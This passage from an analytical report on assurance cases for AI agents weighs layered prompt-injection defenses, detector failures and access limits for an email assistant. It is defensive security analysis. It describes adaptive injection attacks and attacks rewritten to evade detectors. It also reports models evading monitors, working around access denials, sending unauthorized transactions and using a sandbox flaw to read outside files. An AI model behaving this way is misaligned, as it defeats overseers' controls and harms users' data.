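Some actions also face only one of the two checks. In Claude Code, the classifier doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. An injection that needs only such an edit has to get past only the probe and the model.

Anthropic's tables can't settle how often the two layers fail together. The coding and computer-use tests add only the probes, and the browser test adds both layers at once, so there is no separate result for the classifier. The tables do show how the probes combine with another layer, the model's own resistance. The coding rows use the stronger version of Shade, and the models used thinking except where noted:

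| Test | Model | Attempts that succeed, probes off | Probes on | Share of the success rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% | 21% |
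| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 65% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 77% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 100% |

In the coding test alone, the last column ranges from 20% to 93%, so the share of attacks the probes missed varied with the model they protected. A deployer who measured the probes on Opus 5 and multiplied the failure rates would predict an attack success rate of 3.9% for Sonnet 5 with thinking. The measured rate was 15.76%, about four times as high.

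One possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 resists the obvious attacks by itself, so the attacks that succeed against it are subtle ones that the probes also miss, which would be positive covariance. In Claude Code, a probe also only attaches a warning, so its effect depends on whether the model acts on it. But Shade refines its attacks during testing, so the attacks with probes on probably differed from those with probes off, which may explain part of the spread. For Fable 5.1 in computer use, two attempts succeeded in each condition, too few to show that the probes never help there.

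The per-attempt rates also make the probes look more protective than they are against a persistent attacker. The probes cut the per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but Shade still broke all 40 coding scenarios within its 200 attempts.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode as a whole on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he wanted to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but was not convinced. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on August 26, 2026, Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, with variants that worked in three and four of five. Those samples are tiny, but one working attack is enough to show that the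 two layers can fail together. The attack is compatible with the test results because it wasn't among the 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to 4% of scenarios.

### When one safeguard changes another

To stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, a classifier hands some of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier isn't meant to stop injection, but in the coding tests it often intervened during injection attacks, and the older model then had to respond to them.

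Against the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed no injections, so every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so about 89% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have worked.

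Fable 5.1 resisted every attack it answered directly, yet 12.80% of attempts succeeded with probes on. Multiplying Fable 5.1's failure rate of zero by the probes' miss rate would have predicted no successes. That calculation fails because one layer determined which model faced the attack, so Fable 5.1's own failure rate no longer described the system.

These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that the cyber classifier diverted, which may have been the more dangerous ones. Outside testers can't easily check this, because Anthropic now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on. Fallback doesn't fully explain the other models' results, since some attacks succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

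The problem also appeared in Anthropic's browser test, where only one attack got past auto mode. That attack succeeded against Fable 5 and also after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Detectors that are confidently wrong

Some systems use a detector's score to decide whether to run a second check. The detector handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower model or a person. This works only if the attacks the detector would otherwise miss tend to get uncertain scores.

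Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested that condition in June on three freely available detectors. Each gives an input a probability of being an attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one benchmark, kept the threshold fixed, and changed the kind of attack. A fourth detector was a general language model that Biswas asked to judge each input. They missed these shares of attacks:

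| Detector | Jailbreaks | Injected harmful content | Injected change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 8% | 90% | 97% |
| Language model as judge | 8% | 47% | 81% |

The injected text in the last column changes the model's output without adding anything harmful, for example by making the model answer in another language. All four detectors did badly on these attacks, although they differ in developer, size or design. For an invented test set that is half jailbreaks and half attacks of this last type, multiplying the average miss rates of ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 gives an estimate of 15% for the share that gets past both. If the two detectors fail independently within each type, the true share is 24%, and it is higher if they tend to miss the same attacks within a type.

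The detectors also had high confidence in their wrong answers. On average, they gave the attacks they missed between about a 0.1% and 0.7% probability of being attacks. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a second layer would let these attacks through. Biswas acknowledges that the low thresholds, none above 2.8%, partly guarantee this result, but most of the missed attacks scored well below them.

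A standard check of whether a detector's scores match real frequencies (its calibration) can hide this problem. In a test of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on injected harmful content, the usual calibration error was 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because harmless documents made up most of the test, and the detector scored those correctly.

Multiplication sometimes gives nearly the right answer, though. Biswas ran the injections on two small language models, and the larger one followed 41% of them. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of the same injections. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 28% would both pass the detector and work, close to the measured 26%. In this test, the attacks that the detectors missed were about as likely to work as the ones they caught.

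Multiplying can also overstate the risk. When a program rewrote 91 attacks to get past the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. The original attacks had worked on the smaller language model 38.5% of the time, and multiplying that by the 99% miss rate gives 38%. Only 15% of the rewritten attacks both passed the detector and worked, because the rewriting had weakened them. A better rewriting program would presumably succeed more often, and Biswas treats the 15% as a lower bound.

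Using different kinds of detector can help for a similar reason. Aiming attacks at the language-model judge raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%, but the other detectors that Biswas tried caught more of them. ProtectAI-v2's miss rate fell from 68% to 19%, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2's fell from 56% to 4%. These detectors are small and the indirect attacks came from a single benchmark, so the exact rates are weak evidence about Anthropic's probes.

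### What a case must show before it credits a second layer

The joint failure rate of two defense layers always equals the first layer's failure rate times the second layer's failure rate *on attacks that beat the first*. An assurance case that credits a second layer therefore needs that conditional rate. A tester can measure it by running the same attacks with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both. Published results usually leave out at least one of these four setups.

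Evidence for the conditional rate is often thin because few attacks get past the first layer. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on. If those 29 attempts were independent trials, auto mode could still miss up to 10% of the attacks that get past the model. But they came from only ten scenarios, and counting scenarios instead raises the bound to 26%.

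This problem gets worse as the first layer gets better. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the assumption unrealistic in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, but note that realistic tests of the combined system can support standard estimates of its reliability. With such tests, the company doesn't have to claim independence, but it can't claim a lower failure rate than the tests support.

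Such a test can show what a second layer adds only if some attacks get past the first. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put two filters around an agent's tools and ran fixed attacks from AgentDojo. By itself, the filter on tool results reduced the attack success rate from 58% to zero. Adding the filter on outgoing arguments left that rate at zero and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 58%. The second filter might still help against stronger attacks, but this test provides no evidence that it stops attacks the first one misses.

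The company would also have to show that both layers check the action named in its claim, and that the attacker in the test knew about both and could adapt to them together. The test must use the complete system, including any fallback to another model. A deterministic guardrail makes a good second layer because rewording an attack doesn't change the guardrail's rules, but the company still has to count attacks that need only permitted actions in its assurance case.

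Without this evidence, two average failure rates can show at most that both layers fail together no more often than the better one fails alone, and even that assumes neither layer weakens the other. For the two layers in the worked example, this upper limit would be 5.09%, about twice the true joint rate and 20 times the product of the two rates.

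## What evidence should come before access to sensitive tools, and when should access be withdrawn?

Which tools the email assistant should have depends on how much harm a single failure could do, as well as on the measured failure rate. Some security researchers, along with Meta, advise developers to limit an agent's access so that even a successful injection can't do serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, sell agents that read outside text, see private data and take actions, and they rely heavily on learned defenses, monitoring and user confirmation to keep the risk low.

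### Limiting access by design

In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who plants instructions needs all three, so a developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of them.

In a post about the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison argues for assuming the worst case, in which anyone who gets malicious text in front of a model controls everything it does next, including its tool calls. Most injections fail, so this overstates the typical risk, but a design that is safe under this assumption is safe whatever the attack success rate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect better detection to remain brittle, so they ask which useful agents developers can build within strict limits. Willison admires the approach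 but admits that the trade-off isn't popular.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it includes actions such as purchases and deletions. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

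Meta's example is an email bot. Its developer could remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The developer could remove B by running the bot in a test environment without private data, but that would be of little use to our company. Or the developer could restrict C by letting the bot send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C seems the most practical, since users want help with mail from strangers too, and a friend's account can be hacked.

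The rule has gaps, some of which Meta points out. It doesn't stop an injected email from putting false information in the bot's answer, and a user may approve a bad draft without reading it. The rule also covers only one session at a time, but many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an agent can save planted text during routine work and act on it long after any scanner has cleared it. A session that seems free of untrusted input may therefore contain some.

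Developers can also be wrong about which properties their agent has. Before Rehberger's demonstration, someone reading a list of Microsoft's tools might not have counted images in replies as a way to communicate with the outside.

### Deploying in layers

Anthropic took the other position in a March 2026 letter to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. Anthropic argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. It prefers to combine several different defenses, none of which has to be perfect: training against injection, classifiers on the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity, and permission requests. It also trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Claude asks on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as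 in the simplest.

Anthropic also releases its agents in stages. It first gave its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers, used what it learned to build safeguards, and then offered the agent to all paying users. By September, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code. When outside customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behavior, though OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try.

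The best evidence for this position comes from Anthropic's browser tests. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Rehberger's attack on the same model in Claude Code supports the more cautious view.

### How far the two sides disagree

Supporters of layered defenses can point out that strict designs often stop agents from doing their work. CaMeL, for example, completed none of the tasks in one benchmark. Meta's exception for agents that need all three properties usually requires human approval, and Anthropic expects that people will click through the requests when an agent takes hundreds of actions per session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees toward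 less governed tools. Anthropic also argued in March that phishing and ransomware were still more profitable for most attackers than attacking agents, which gave developers time to learn from real use.

The other side can reply that Anthropic expects those economics to change, while the company's claim has to cover the coming year. It can also quote Anthropic, which writes in its own letter that no model will ever be perfectly robust and that designs that depend on perfect model behavior will eventually fail. Anthropic adds there that it is more productive to ask how much damage could be done than whether someone can compromise the model. OpenAI likewise tells businesses never to rely solely on a model that reviews actions to prevent effects that "must not occur automatically".

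The two sides agree that the worst outcomes need hard limits, but disagree about how much else needs them. Meta's rule would require supervision for every outside message from an agent that has read both private data and strangers' mail, while Anthropic lets a classifier make many such decisions. The case for limiting access is stronger when the harm is severe and irreversible, because a rule about recipients also holds against attackers that no test has covered. For mistakes that a user can easily undo, such as a misplaced calendar entry, learned defenses may be enough, and strict isolation is harder to justify.

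Meta may also move closer to the other side, since it is researching "oversight agents" that could give the approval. An oversight agent is also a learned defense, so a developer would need results from adaptive attack tests before calling it reliable.

### What official bodies ask for

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. It advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. They should put fixed limits on actions first and treat attempts to keep malicious text away from the model as secondary. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

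David C also recommends a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, this is stricter than Meta's rule, which would let an assistant read strangers' mail and private files together if it couldn't send anything. Under the NCSC's principle, an assistant reading a stranger's mail would lose access to the private files, because the stranger has no right to open them.

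In the United States, official work has so far produced advice on testing and a collection of comments. After early experiments on hijacked agents, NIST concluded that tests need to be adaptive and that shared test frameworks need continuous improvement. In January 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on agent security, which may inform future guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarize the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, which imposes no requirements. Commenters widely agreed that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. In its own comment, Anthropic complained that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and that this leaves regulated companies unable to make informed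 decisions about risk.

The European Union has a binding rule, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that most of the act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed the high-risk rules:

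| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for uses listed in Annex III of the act | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of products already under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the change covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, including Article 15. Providers of high-risk systems must still have a system and a plan for monitoring them after sale, and Steptoe reports that the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027.

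An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk under the act, but software that screens job applicants generally is. The NCSC's example of indirect injection is a CV with hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

None of these bodies sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of tests or a confidence level. The company therefore has to choose its own limit and justify it, as it would under the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

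### Three grants for the email assistant

OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. It calls this the "maximum completed effect". For the email assistant, the answer depends on which of three kinds of access the company grants:

| Grant | Meta's properties | Most serious effect before another decision | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
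|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | A and B | A false answer to the user | Inspection of every route by which data could leave |
| Draft for approval | A and B, with C supervised | A harmful draft | Review of the approval code, and tests of whether users notice bad drafts |
| Send freely | A, B and C | Private files in a stranger's inbox | Adaptive attack tests on the complete system |

With read-only access, the assistant can open mail and private files and answer its user, but it can't send anything. The main claim is that no data leaves, and engineers can support it by checking the tools, the links and images in replies, and any requests to websites. If that check is complete, attack success rates hardly matter for this claim. They still matter for the claim that the assistant's answers are reliable, since an injected email could still cause the assistant to tell the user, falsely, that a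 supplier has changed its bank account.

The company has to enforce the restriction through permissions. In OpenAI's tests of mostly low-stakes office tasks, Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error and looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This happened without anyone attacking the model, so an instruction not to send mail would be weak evidence that it won't. The company can also limit what would be exposed if it missed a way around the restriction. Anthropic notes that an agent that needs to read email doesn't necessarily need to read all of it.

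Under a draft-for-approval grant, the assistant writes a message, and the software sends it only if the user approves. Dongol's proof supports this grant if the approval covers the exact message, recipient and attachments. It does not support relying on a model that has only learned to pause for approval.

OpenAI has measured the effect of its learned pause in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the model caused an outcome of each kind, with and without the written policy on when to ask for confirmation:

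| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a lot. For Astra, it made little difference to leaks or outside messages, and the small rise in leaks could be chance. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to how often these failures happen in ordinary work. But the results show that an assistant can leak data without an attacker, and that the company shouldn't count the learned pause as a strong barrier to leaks.

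When ordinary code handles the approval step, the weak point is the user. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the data affected and the destination, because they learn little from a familiar tool's name. That should help, but the published evidence on users' attention, such as Claude Code's 93% approval rate, is indirect. The company needs to know how often its own staff would notice an injected recipient or attachment, and it could measure this by planting some in drafts.

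Requiring a person to approve each message also doesn't remove the risk from read access. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person checks every reply, the agent has already seen the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. Allowing an agent to send approved messages therefore also requires the evidence for the read-only grant.

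Permission to **send freely** has all three of Meta's properties, so it depends on the learned defenses. Published results for these vary widely. No attack email worked on OpenAI's dots agents, but the stronger Shade attack succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with Fable 5.1's probes on.

The dots test is the closest to an office inbox, but it used OpenAI's tools and OpenAI's attacker. The company would need an adaptive test of its own complete system, with enough different scenarios. It would also need an estimate of how many malicious emails to expect, since even a small chance of a successful attack per email adds up over a year. Attack tests don't measure leaks that happen without an attacker, so the company would need separate evidence about those.

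The company can also grant partial access. If the software lets the assistant send freely only to a fixed list of recipients, the company can support much of its claim about leaks by reviewing code. The attack tests then matter mainly for showing what an injected email could make the assistant say to people on the list.

### Moving from one grant to the next

OpenAI advises businesses to set a "clear expansion gate" before giving an agent more reach. It says the security team should first write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which actions need approval. The team should also confirm that monitoring and recovery still work, and rehearse its response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. OpenAI doesn't specify a pass mark for any of these steps.

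If the system only drafts messages at first, the company gains records it can use in the case for letting the system send them. It can count how many drafts users rejected and find out why. But three months without an incident is weak evidence that the system resists attacks, because perhaps nobody attacked it. OpenAI recommends testing with harmful instructions embedded in otherwise useful content, then checking the affected system after each attempt to confirm that the limit held.

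### What should reopen the case

An assurance case describes a system on a particular date, so it can become outdated. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which engineers link claims to data from the running system. When the data change, engineers can see which parts of the argument need review.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that, if crossed, would cast doubt on the claim. If the case claims that injected emails rarely lead the model to try to send an outside message, a suitable indicator is the number of such messages that the guardrail blocks. The number of emails the assistant sends per day isn't a safety performance indicator, because no value of it would contradict the case.

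Successful attacks are a poor indicator by themselves because they should be rare. In the earlier example of 20 malicious emails a week, the company expected about one hijacking a year. If the true rate were twice that, the company would have about a 35% chance of seeing no hijackings in the first six months, even if it detected every one. Blocked attempts accumulate faster. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack early.

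Some changes should reopen the case before any indicator moves.

After a switch to a new model, the previous test results describe the old one. Changing the model's settings, or the rule for when requests go to a fallback model, can matter as much as switching models.

New tools and new versions of existing tools need review. OpenAI warns that an update may add a "write" action to a connector that can only read today, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. Tools that run on someone else's servers are harder to monitor. Anthropic notes that the operator of such a tool can change its behavior after the customer has approved it, and the agent can't detect the change. Combinations of tools also need review, since a tool that reads files and a tool that sends mail may each be acceptable alone but risky together.

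When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported figures from the Gray Swan benchmark for the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed. They were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models. By then the reported benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests let some requests fall back to older models. A company using either model with a 3% limit would have met it on the first figures and exceeded it on the second, without changing anything itself.

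An incident can be a reason to review an assurance case, even if it happened at another company. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 saw it use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The partner then investigated and found that Fable 5, which was already on the market, had used the same flaw. No injection was involved, but any assurance case that relied on a similar sandbox to contain a hijacked agent would have needed review, even if it covered only the older model.

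### When the tests themselves change

The evidence in a case can also become outdated. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI retired two of its injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models scored at or near the maximum. This was reasonable, but a company whose case cited those scores has no matching figure for Astra. The old tests would still be useful for detecting regressions in new models, and OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks for that purpose. OpenAI may also retire its main test of direct injection, since Astra already resists 99.99% of those attacks.

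Developers sometimes publish incorrect results. Some of Gray Swan's test runs were labeled "without thinking" but had thinking on, because the API its software used to call the model had a new default that turned thinking on unless the caller specified otherwise. Anthropic published corrected figures for coding and computer use in the Fable 5.1 card.

In the corrected results for the computer-use test without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking on and 3.57% with it off, an about twentyfold difference. A company that had turned thinking off to save money and cited the mislabeled runs would have had no valid evidence for the setting it used.

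Smaller corrections to system cards are common. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that carried the name of the model's sister, Mythos 5. OpenAI revised some of Astra's health results because of a faulty configuration and noted the date of the change. An assurance case should therefore cite a system card's version as well as its title, and someone should check for updates.

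### Withdrawing access

When a trigger occurs, the company has to decide whether the assistant keeps its access during the review. Suspending automatic sending for a week is inconvenient, but emailing a file to a stranger is worse because it can't be undone. The company could return the assistant to drafting until the review is finished, which would let most of the work continue.

OpenAI distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its authority. Ending a task may leave a valid access token, a temporary digital key, with another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already in progress. Responders need to be able to do both and check that both worked. OpenAI recommends removing only as much permission as is needed to contain the problem. It also prefers permissions that expire to permanent ones. If the right to send mail lapses every few months unless someone renews it,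 a forgotten review ends access instead of leaving it in place.

No published source specifies how many blocked attempts, or how large a rise in attack success rate, should lead a company to withdraw access. The company should choose its triggers before launch, because agreeing on them will be harder once staff depend on the assistant.

### Who checks the evidence?

Most of the test results come from the companies that sell the models, and people who want the product often decide whether to deploy it. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the sandbox incident and some earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests.

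Outsiders can also check how a developer presents its results. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the models had become worse in several respects, including resistance to prompt injection. The card disclosed this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", which Simula considers the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the models as better than the evidence showed. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about some other matters.

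Whether resistance to injection got worse depends on the comparison. It improved on the Gray Swan benchmark, where, according to The Decoder, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. The criticism of how the results were presented is easier to confirm, because the next card has a similar pattern. In the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model is its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the success rate of the stronger attacker, Shade, appears much further into the document. Anthropic published both results, so a company that reads only the summary is partly to blame for missing the Shade result.

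Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Simula reviewed the documents without testing the models. Such a review can find a buried regression, but it could not have found the mislabeled thinking runs, because the error was in how Gray Swan had run the test. Finding that error required access to the test configuration, which a company can ask its supplier to give to an independent reviewer.
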